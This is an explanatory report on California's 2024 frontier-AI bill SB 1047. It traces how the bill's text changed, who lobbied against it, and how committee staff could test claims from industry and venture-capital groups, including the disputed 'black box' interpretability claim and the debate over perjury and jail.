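# Industry and venture-capital briefings against frontier AI bills, and how legislative staff weighed them

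## What was SB 1047, and how do outside claims reach the staff who analyse a bill?

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful artificial-intelligence models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February. Both houses of the Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. US state lawmakers had introduced some 600 AI bills that year by early June, most of them about particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* called SB 1047 the clearest example of a bill aimed at the models.

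SB 1047 targeted frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. Trade groups, investors and think tanks fought it with counter-briefing, the use of letters, meetings, memos, polls and testimony to persuade legislators and their staff against a bill. Safety groups briefed the same people in favour of SB 1047. Staff had to use both sets of material when almost nobody independent had checked either.

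In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes or backs it. Wiener was SB 1047's author, though press reports often call him its sponsor. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

### What developers would have had to do

The final text applied only to very large models. The computing used to train a model is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. The enrolled version (the one both houses had passed) of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training both used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing rates when training began. Staff of the California Assembly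 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the computing threshold at roughly ten times what any model existing in June 2024 had used. From 2027 a state agency could change that threshold by regulation, but only the Legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from inflation adjustments.

A model could also be covered through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. For smaller fine-tunes, responsibility was meant to stay with the original developer. This mattered most for open-source models, which in this debate means models whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. However, the definition of a "covered model derivative" included copies fine-tuned with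 less than 3×10^25 FLOP only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left copies fine-tuned below both thresholds outside either definition, probably because of a drafting error.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy of it, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and any derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. Critics called this a "kill switch", and staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) used the same phrase, in quotation marks, for an earlier, broader version.

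Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, release was unlawful. The term covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
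- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Once a model was in use, the bill required its developer to send the state Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. From 2026, an outside auditor would have to check compliance every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

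The Attorney General could have sued developers for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The main penalty was at most 10 percent of the market price of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. This penalty applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. To judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", a court would have compared its protocol with those of other companies building similarly powerful models.

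### How the text changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September, so any statement about what the bill required needs a date. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was markedly stricter on several points that critics later attacked. The terms below come from the Legislature's texts and, for 20 March and 20 June, from committee summaries.

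| Version (2024) | Safety standard | Perjury | Full shutdown | Fine-tuned models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, introduced | Before training, the developer determines whether it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability (a "positive safety determination") | Developer certifies a positive determination under penalty of perjury | All copies and derivatives on any computer in a person's custody, control or possession | Every modified copy is a derivative, however much retraining it has had | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology; Attorney General seeks civil penalties |
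| 20 March and 8 April | Same test; good-faith errors excused if the developer reports them and stops operating the model | Same | Same | Same | Penalty up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost without labour; deletion or shutdown orders only after harm or an imminent threat |
| 16 April to 16 May; Senate passes the bill 21 May | Same test, now an optional route to a "limited duty exemption" | Extends to the annual certification | Same | Same | Same |
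| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than full or practical certainty | Same | Only copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator; models under standard, non-negotiated licences exempt | Fine-tuning with over 25% of the original computing yields a separate model | Penalty becomes a share of computing cost |
| 20 June | Exemption abolished; "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk for all covered models | Annual certification stays | Models and derivatives the developer controls | 3×10^25 FLOP replaces the 25% rule | Division moves to the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board |
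| 3 September, enrolled, with the amendments of 19 and 22 August | "Reasonable care" | Clause gone; signed statement instead | Same as 20 June | 3×10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Division dropped, nine-member board kept; main penalty only for harm or an imminent threat |
| 29 September | Governor vetoes the bill | | | | |

The intermediate texts show when each change came. The California Legislature's 8 April version keeps the February shutdown definition word for word. The "limited duty exemption" appears in its 16 April version, and Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* confirms that senators voted in May on the "reasonably exclude" test. "Reasonable assurance" first appears in the 5 June version, after the bill had left the Senate. Another version followed on 3 July, and the law firm Orrick (2024), describing the bill that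 month, gave the same two size thresholds as the final version.

The August amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported the removal of the perjury clause, the change to "reasonable care" and the new $10 million threshold. It also reported that Anthropic had persuaded legislators to remove language on legal action by the Attorney General. That overstates the change, because the enrolled text still lets the Attorney General sue, with the main penalty tied to actual harm or an imminent threat.

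Most of the changes loosened the bill. The June committee amendments are the exception, since they took away an exemption and added outside audits.

### The path of a claim

A claim about a bill usually enters the Legislature in a position letter or a lobbyist's meeting. The first person to consider it seriously is a committee consultant, a legislative employee who analyses bills for a committee and drafts amendments. (The Senate Judiciary Committee calls its consultants counsel.) The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024), a typical source of such claims, described SB 1047's requirements after the first hearing as "confusing and infeasible" and argued that the federal government was already handling the issue appropriately.

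The consultant writes the bill analysis, a public document that explains the bill, quotes both sides and comments. For many committee members, it is the only detailed account of the bill they will read. Senate Judiciary's analysis of SB 1047 is 38 pages long and carries one set of initials. It was based on the text of 20 March. Plural Policy, a bill tracker, dates the analysis to 29 March, and the hearing was on 2 April. So staff had at most nine days with the amended text, and anyone who wanted to respond to the analysis had four days, including a weekend. The next committee, Governmental Organization, also left four days between its analysis and its hearing in April.

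Legislative staff had many bills to analyse besides SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee counted 650 measures referred to it in the 2023–24 session and listed five attorneys on its staff, or about 130 measures each over two years. A staff member with that workload can read a bill closely and compare a letter with it, but cannot commission an experiment or an economic model.

At the hearing, the main witnesses on each side usually get about two minutes each. Other people in the queue give only their name, organisation and position. Two minutes is far too short to show that a requirement is infeasible rather than just assert it, so each side makes most of its case in writing.

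Staff then negotiate committee amendments with the bill's author, often before the hearing, and a claim that reaches this stage can change the bill even if it is wrong. Wiener made the changes of 5 June to address industry concerns, according to MultiState. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that a misreading of "reasonable assurance" as a demand for certainty probably helped to remove that standard from the bill. We can't tell from an amendment alone whether the author accepted it because the objection was sound or because a small concession might win a vote.

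The bill then went through more committees, including Appropriations. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records that senators there placed it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs, on 6 May and set a further hearing for 16 May. After the Senate vote, the bill went through committees again in the Assembly, where staff could draw on the earlier analysis. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 18 June quotes Senate Judiciary's at length and says that it will not cover the same ground again. It also describes the penalty as a share of development cost excluding labour, which was the April wording, although the 5 June text had switched to computing cost. The first analysis matters so much because a statement in it may reach later readers without anyone checking it again, as seems to have happened here.

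On the floor, lobbying shifts from committee staff to the offices of individual members. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dates the Assembly vote to 28 August and the final Senate vote to 29 August. The counts were 48–16 and 30–9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, which mirrors the Wikipedia article on the bill. The governor received the bill on 9 September and had until the end of the month to act on it. This last stage is the hardest for outsiders to observe because it has no hearing or published staff analysis. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and he gave his reasons in a short message.

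### Unreviewed claims, and three kinds of them

An unreviewed claim is one that nobody independent of its author had checked before staff used it. Examples include a trade group's position letter, even if the group's own lawyers checked it, and an advocacy group's memo on catastrophic risk. A preprint, which is a research paper posted before other researchers have reviewed it for publication, also counts, even if its authors have no stake in the bill and explain their methods in full. An unreviewed claim may still be true. Staff sometimes put unreviewed material into their own work. In the June analysis, they took the figure for GPT-4's training data from specifications leaked on Twitter and warned readers that the specifications might be unreliable.

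How much the lack of review matters depends on what sort of claim it is.

Some claims are about a bill's wording, such as the claim that developers had to certify something under penalty of perjury. A consultant can check these in minutes by opening the current version, so lack of independent review matters little. When such claims are wrong, it is usually because the text has changed. A letter that describes the February version accurately may be wrong by September. Claims about how a court would apply the words are harder to check. Brookings points out that "reasonable care" has hundreds of years of precedent behind it and "reasonable assurance" is less well established, so a lawyer could predict the effect of the first with more confidence.

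Other claims concern what is technically possible, such as CalChamber's claim of "infeasible" requirements, or whether a developer can rule out a dangerous capability in a model it has not yet trained. Staff can't check these claims just by reading the bill. Someone has to run experiments or know the relevant research, and in 2024 the research on several of the central questions was limited, recent and unreviewed.

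The remaining kind of claim is a prediction. Opponents forecast that companies would leave California, and supporters forecast disasters if the state did nothing. No reviewer could have verified either forecast in 2024, so a consultant could at most ask what each was based on and whether similar forecasts about earlier laws had come true.

Actual briefings mix the three. One argument is that developers will stop releasing open models because the bill holds them responsible for what strangers do with the copies. This combines a reading of the liability provisions, a technical assumption that developers cannot prevent the misuse, and a forecast of how companies will respond. The legal reading may be right and the forecast wrong, or the reverse. CalChamber's preference for federal action, by contrast, is a judgement about who ought to govern AI, so checking facts cannot settle it. Federal law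 can also displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption, and under its enrolled text SB 1047 would yield to any federal law that did so.

The governor vetoed SB 1047 before it could take effect, so predictions about its effects cannot be tested directly. The bill's wording is on record and technical research has continued, but evidence on the predictions must come from what companies did while the bill was pending and from the laws that other legislators passed later.

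## Who briefed against SB 1047, and what did they give to staff?

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 from the start, and investors and start-up founders joined them in late spring. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported on 7 June that groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed it since February, and that some founders had become much more vocal over the previous month.

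CalChamber led a coalition of eight associations. Three of the others represent technology companies: TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The remaining four represent advertisers, manufacturers, market researchers and businesses that want fewer lawsuits. Few of their members would ever train a frontier model, so they were probably concerned about the precedent the bill would set on liability.

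Large AI developers took part both directly and through associations. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against SB 1047 or members of an association that was. Transformer acknowledged that membership is weak evidence of a company's own view. Anthropic later suggested amendments rather than simply opposing the bill. An Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis cited by Transformer lists IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, and Meta as having "concerns".

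The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) disclosed its stake in a letter to Wiener, reporting over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and advises very young companies, was the other prominent investor.

Both presented themselves as defenders of small companies against large ones. Transformer objected that both owned stakes in OpenAI, but those stakes don't tell us much about their motives. They were a reason to oppose a bill that would regulate OpenAI, but also a reason to welcome one that held back OpenAI's smaller rivals. Their many start-up investments are a simpler explanation for their opposition.

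Some opponents were further from the industry. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, hosted a joint letter asking for substantial changes or the bill's withdrawal. *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* argued that California would become an outlier from the approach that a bipartisan group of US senators had suggested. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, called the proposal "troubling". Bloomberg Law noted that her institute receives money from companies including Google and IBM. Li had also founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. These ties don't make her argument wrong, but a staff member who took her for a disinterested academic would have overlooked them.

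The opponents' spending on SB 1047 is unclear. California's quarterly lobbying reports list an organisation's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but they don't break that total down by bill.

### What the documents contained

The trade groups wrote to committees while staff were still preparing their first analysis. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology association that campaigned separately from CalChamber's coalition, sent its letter on 11 March. The coalition sent a longer letter, published by CCIA (2024), on 26 March, six days after the amendments it addressed and a week before Senate Judiciary's hearing on 2 April. In August, before the Assembly's final vote, members received CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, a short list of reasons to vote no.

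| Date (2024) | Document | Recipients | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Chamber of Progress letter | Senate Judiciary Committee | Three footnotes, on the uses of AI in government and the size of California's AI industry |
| 26 March | Coalition letter published by CCIA | Senate Judiciary Committee, with copies to its consultant, Wiener's office, Republican staff and the governor's legislative office | One footnote, to a White House fact sheet |
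| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz letter | Wiener | 42 footnotes, of which 25 are to the bill, statutes, court cases and similar legal sources |
| August | CalChamber floor alert | Assembly members | Links to federal web pages, and a quotation from Nancy Pelosi |

Chamber of Progress gave the least support for its main claim. It told the committee that the bill made developers speculate about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality", but none of its three footnotes concerns the risks of AI. It praised one part of the bill, a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

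The coalition's letter was more useful to a consultant because it tied its objections to numbered sections of the bill. For example, the coalition pointed out that developers couldn't make the "positive safety determination" before training, as the March text required, because they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Later amendments addressed this defect. The coalition also claimed, wrongly, that the rule stopped developers from training frontier models at all. A developer that couldn't rule out the hazards could still train the model if it put the bill's safeguards in place. A consultant reading the bill could have accepted the first objection and rejected the second.

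The coalition's predictions were harder for staff to use because the coalition cited nothing to support them. It forecast that the computing threshold would be obsolete within a year and that developers would move to other states.

Andreessen Horowitz cited far more sources than anyone else. Its letter replied to one from Wiener, published by SafeSecureAI (2024), in which he accused the firm and Y Combinator of inaccuracy. Most of the legal footnotes are easy to check, but some of the factual ones don't support the sentences they're attached to. For the claim that early-stage start-ups routinely spend over $100 million on training, Andreessen Horowitz cited a newspaper article about how much investors were giving AI start-ups, which isn't the same as training costs. For the benefits of open-source models, it cited its own submission to a federal agency. Only one footnote cites an academic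 study, which is about information overload in companies' financial disclosures.

CalChamber wrote its floor alert after the late-August amendments had removed the perjury clause. It acknowledged that amendments had "touched on" perjury and the timing of safety checks, but still told Assembly members that no amendment could repair the bill. It also warned that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, without mentioning that phishing would have counted only if it did harm on the catastrophic scale the bill set. A busy Assembly member might easily have taken the definition to cover ordinary fraud.

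Y Combinator sent its June letter to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico newsletter. About 140 start-ups signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that they included health and finance companies. The signatures were good evidence that founders were worried, but not that they had read the bill correctly. Wiener called the letter's best-known claim, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", categorically false.

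On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association also wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, saying that the bill would harm the state's economy and stifle innovation (NVCA, 2024).

Other material was meant for the public and reached staff as bulk messages. Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Transformer reported that the site claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". On 19 June the firm also published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an explainer in which its partner Midha (2024) said that developers would be legally liable for what others did with their models. Chamber of Progress started an online petition the same week. Staff can use the number of form letters to gauge how many people care about a bill, but additional copies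 of the same letter add no evidence.

### Why access mattered

Ronak Daylami, CalChamber's lead advocate on the bill, signed the coalition's letter. She had worked in the Capitol for nearly ten years before moving to a law firm and then, in March 2022, to CalChamber. Her last Capitol job was chief consultant of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard SB 1047 in June 2024. She had also advised the committee's chairman during negotiations on the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law.

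Someone who has written bill analyses knows what a consultant needs from a letter, and when. The coalition's letter met those needs by quoting the current text, giving section numbers, and going directly to the consultant before the analysis came out. A researcher who had never dealt with the Legislature might have made an equally sound objection but sent it late or cited an old version of the bill.

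There's no sign that Daylami's former post gave CalChamber control over her old committee, which passed the bill despite CalChamber's opposition. The bill's sponsors also had excellent access, since they were working with its author. Most outside experts had neither kind of access. Wiener's team met critics too. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that he and others had dealt with Wiener's office early on, but had come out against the bill publicly because the changes didn't satisfy them.

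CalChamber's access has since grown. In December 2025 Newsom launched the California Innovation Council to advise the state on technology policy, and CalChamber (2025) announced that Daylami would serve on the council's working group for technology, economic development and workforce.

### The case for regulating uses and waiting for federal standards

Behind the detailed objections was a general argument about what governments should regulate, and it doesn't depend on the exaggerated claims.

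The opponents' argument starts from the fact that a frontier model is a general-purpose product. The same model can help a student with chemistry homework or someone who wants to make a poison, and its developer often can't see how it is being used, especially once people have downloaded their own copies. The opponents therefore wanted the law to target harmful uses and the people responsible for them. CalChamber compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks, so new duties on developers would add a lot of cost but little protection.

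The opponents also doubted that a state could identify dangerous models in advance. SB 1047 judged danger by computing power and cost, but a small model trained on the wrong data may be riskier than a large one built carefully. Andreessen Horowitz cited the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than today's phones.

Finally, nobody had agreed on how to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks. The federal government was working on a method through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its new AI Safety Institute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share their safety-test results. In the coalition letter CCIA published, the associations proposed letting the institute finish its work and then tying safety protocols to its standards. Otherwise,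 companies might spend heavily to meet Californian rules that federal ones would soon contradict.

I find the point about missing standards the most persuasive part of this.

The argument about existing crimes is weaker, because criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, and no penalty can undo mass casualties. Criminal law also does little to make a developer protect a model from theft.

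The two halves of the argument are also in tension. The coalition praised a federal order that put duties on model developers during training and before release, but it also said the law should not do this. Its members could consistently want those duties to be federal and based on better tests, but then they would be objecting to who regulates and when, rather than to regulating models at all.

Waiting also carried a risk, because the next president could cancel Biden's executive order. Staff could have known this in March 2024, although they could not have known who would win the election. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Donald Trump planned to scale back the order, and he revoked it the following month.

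### The "black box" claim

Andreessen Horowitz made one technical claim in 2023 that can be tested, unlike most of the opponents' forecasts. It concerned the "black box" problem, which is that engineers can read every number inside a trained model but usually can't explain how those numbers produce a particular answer. Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to work this out.

On 6 December 2023, Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told a US Senate forum on AI risk that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). He argued that open-source models are safe because anyone can inspect them, so heavy regulation would be unnecessary. He named no advance and cited no research, although the same statement criticised people who warn of AI disasters for offering little or no data.

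The firm had made much the same claim elsewhere. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* quotes a nearly identical sentence, with "resolved" in place of "solved", from a 2023 letter to President Biden and a submission to a House of Lords inquiry. The inquiry's deadline for evidence was 5 September 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. If the firm met that deadline, it had been making the claim for three months by the time Casado wrote to the Senate. Signatories of the letter to Biden included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack.

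Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability work, called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that researchers don't understand how neural networks work. Carmack then admitted that he hadn't proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", and Casado conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

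Lovely and *If Anyone Builds It* both criticize the industry, so their choice of quotations deserves some caution. But Nanda and Gao worked for companies that the bill would have regulated, and the people who made the admissions had themselves signed or made the claim.

Later research points the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025), whose co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out what the field had yet to solve. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) went further, arguing that years of such work had failed to explain how AI systems behave. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047, and many in the field are more hopeful than he is. But the optimists were still talking about the future. In April 2025 Anthropic's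 chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

In its August 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz didn't repeat the claim that engineers could explain a model's reasoning. The claim would have conflicted with the opposition's other arguments. Opponents were telling staff that it was close to impossible to check a trained model for dangerous capabilities, but such checks would be much easier if engineers could explain the model's reasoning. A consultant could have exposed the claim with one call to an interpretability researcher.

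## Would SB 1047 have sent AI developers to jail?

An earlier version of SB 1047 could have sent someone to jail, but only for knowingly lying to the state of California. Legislators removed the perjury clause, the only basis for a criminal charge, before they passed the bill. But in a June 2024 letter, the startup accelerator Y Combinator wrote that the penalty for perjury could land developers in jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, quoted the sentence and called it a scare tactic.

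Y Combinator's statement was partly accurate. The June versions required certificates under penalty of perjury, and perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, as Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* noted. But Y Combinator was wrong about what a person would have to do to commit perjury.

The word "developers" probably added to the confusion. Most people think of a software developer as a programmer, but the bill used the word for the person or company that trained a covered model. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate, so an ordinary programmer would not have done so.

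### Mild and strong versions of the claim

CalChamber made a mild and fair version of the claim in April, when it objected to "potentially criminal liability" and tied this to the certificates. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected more loosely to liability "both criminal and civil", without separating the crime of lying from the civil penalties for breaking the safety rules.

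Andreessen Horowitz published a mild and a strong version of the jail claim on the same web page. In the introduction to its June interview with Midha, the firm warned that developers could be jailed for perjury if they misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new state agency. This was nearly right, but it left out that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate. In the interview itself, Midha gave the strong version, which resembled Y Combinator's. He attacked the idea of criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad" and predicted that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance the technology.

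Chamber of Progress said that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it "does not have a hazardous capability". The group called this "an impossible task" and said that failing at it could lead to a perjury charge. The words about hazardous capability come from the 5 June text, where they set the condition for an optional exemption. To claim the exemption, a developer only had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model met the condition. A developer unwilling to give that assurance could follow the bill's safety rules instead. Chamber of Progress mentioned neither this option nor the lower standard.

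Brookings quotes an even more extreme critic, who claimed that the agency would have "police powers" to jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. The agency's actual job was to review certificates, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General about possible violations.

### What officers had to swear to

The statements that could have led to a perjury charge varied between versions of the bill. The 8 April text required one certificate to be made under penalty of perjury, and the 16 April text required three.

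| Version (2024) | Before training | Around release | Every year | Clause excusing good-faith errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Sworn, if the developer claimed it could rule out hazardous capabilities | Required in some cases, but not sworn | Required in some cases, but not sworn | Yes |
| 16 April and 5 June | Sworn, if the developer claimed the exemption | Sworn, if the developer relied on test results for the exemption | Sworn, for models without the exemption | Yes |
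| 3 July | None | Sworn, within 30 days of first release | Sworn, while the model was in use | No |

A developer claiming the exemption had to certify a model before training it, when the model did not yet exist. The good-faith clause partly made up for this. A developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other safety rules.

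This protection ended in June, along with the exemption it belonged to. Developers no longer had to swear to anything before training, but honest signers now had to rely on general perjury law for protection.

By 3 July, the officer signing the annual certificate had to swear that the company had complied with the bill's safety rules. The California Legislature's text for that date also specified what the certificate had to contain:

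- the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", and how large they might be;
- the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them;
- how the officer had verified compliance, including what they had read and what testing supported the certificate.

From 2028, the certificate would also have included the latest outside audit.

### Three certificates

A person commits perjury in California by willfully stating, under oath or penalty of perjury, something material that they know is false. "Material" roughly means important enough to affect the decision the statement is used for. The prosecutor has to prove both that the statement was false and that the signer knew it was.

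Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, described a scenario that Chamber of Progress reprinted. A hacker with poor English writes his own malicious code, then asks a model for a professional-sounding email from the IT director of a wastewater plant. He uses the email to steal passwords. Ball suggested that the AI company might face a perjury investigation and compared this to prosecuting Ford because someone used a Mustang in a bank heist.

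If the company's officer had honestly reported its tests and its view of the risks, the hacker's later attack would not make that report a lie, even if the officer had never thought of phishing. Under the 3 July text, the attack probably wouldn't have counted as a critical harm either, because the bill's cyberattack category required the model to have given "precise instructions" for the attack.

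A careless chief technology officer might skim a two-page summary and sign, sincerely believing that the staff had run every required test when they had missed one. The missing test may well be material, but signing would not have been perjury, because the officer didn't know the certificate was false. The company would still have broken the safety rules, and the Attorney General could have sought civil penalties.

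Two things limit this protection for careless signers. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. An officer who signed without knowing whether anybody had tested the model could therefore face prosecution, unlike one who sincerely believed the tests had taken place. The July text also required officers to describe their own checks, so an officer who falsely claimed to have studied the full results would be knowingly lying.

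Finally, an officer who certifies tests knowing that nobody ran them would clearly commit the offence, whether or not anyone ever misuses the model. A better comparison than Ball's Ford example would be an executive who swears that the company ran crash tests when it didn't.

### How far to trust the rebuttals

Wiener read the law the same way in his letter of 1 July. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, as it does on a tax return or a driver's licence application, and that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions are not perjury.

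The bill's author overstated his case in the same letter when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill's text of 3 July, two days after the letter, let the Attorney General enforce any provision of the act, and the civil penalty didn't depend on a catastrophe. Brookings also describes the earlier versions as allowing lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

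A Brookings commentary backed Wiener on perjury and added that prosecutors rarely bring the charge and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is so hard to prove. It appeared on 27 September, about a month after the Legislature had voted.

Wiener's reading got better support from an opponent of the bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which conceded in its August reply to him that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. The firm defended its milder statement that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases", but did not argue that a developer could commit perjury by failing to foresee misuse. Committee staff could have reached the same conclusion by reading the perjury statute, although few of their published comments dealt with criminal liability.

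### The critics' better argument

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about uncertainty. Nobody can know the chance that a safety protocol will fail as precisely as taxpayers usually know their income. The firm argued that officers would have to judge which risks to include and how to describe them, and could face a criminal charge if they left out a dire one.

The firm exaggerated when it added that this danger existed "regardless of likelihood". The bill asked about harms that a model might "reasonably" cause, and an officer who left out a remote possibility in good faith would not be knowingly lying. Still, after a disaster, a prosecutor could make an honest judgement look dishonest. If an engineer had emailed the officer to say that the safeguards were weak, and the officer had disagreed and certified a low risk, the prosecutor could present the email as proof that the officer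 knew the certification was false.

Brookings acknowledges the worry that an "ambitious prosecutor" might use the clause this way. The bill gave civil enforcement mainly to the Attorney General, but perjury is an ordinary felony, so a county district attorney could also have brought the charge. Even an executive who was acquitted could have faced years of investigation and legal fees.

*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* also argues that because leading researchers disagree about how to protect models, developers would struggle to declare under penalty of perjury that they had done so appropriately. This is a good objection to the standard's vagueness. But the article quotes the bill as covering "all covered model derivatives", followed by an ellipsis. In the 3 July text, the next words are "controlled by the developer", so an officer would not have had to swear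 that the company had protected copies it no longer controlled.

Opponents could also point to one official figure. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* cited a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in county incarceration costs from the bill's expansion of felony perjury, and Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* noted that the committee had listed incarceration among the bill's leading costs. That amount would pay to jail only a few people, and the estimate doesn't show whether honest mistakes would count as perjury.

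Fear of prosecution could still have changed how people behaved. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative. This seems likely to me. The firm cited research on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. It gave less support for its prediction that the clause would discourage AI development, and named no developer that had changed its plans because of the clause.

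In its letter, the firm also objected to an outdated requirement that developers swear to the risks of products "even before those products are made commercially available". By 3 July, the annual certificate applied to models in commercial or public use, and the other sworn certificate was due after first release.

Some founders were still worried after these changes. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the start-up Kentaurus AI, said he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same", including the sworn certificate (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

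Legislators could have answered much of this by restoring a good-faith clause and applying it to the remaining certificates. They later did something similar in SB 53, another California bill on frontier models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to that bill exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances from its ban on false or misleading claims.

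### After the August amendments

Wiener chose to drop the perjury clause instead. Under the enrolled text, a senior officer would have signed a statement of compliance without swearing to it under penalty of perjury. Brookings reports that the change replaced the criminal penalty with California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. An officer who invented test results could therefore have exposed the company to a civil suit, but would not have faced a perjury charge under SB 1047.

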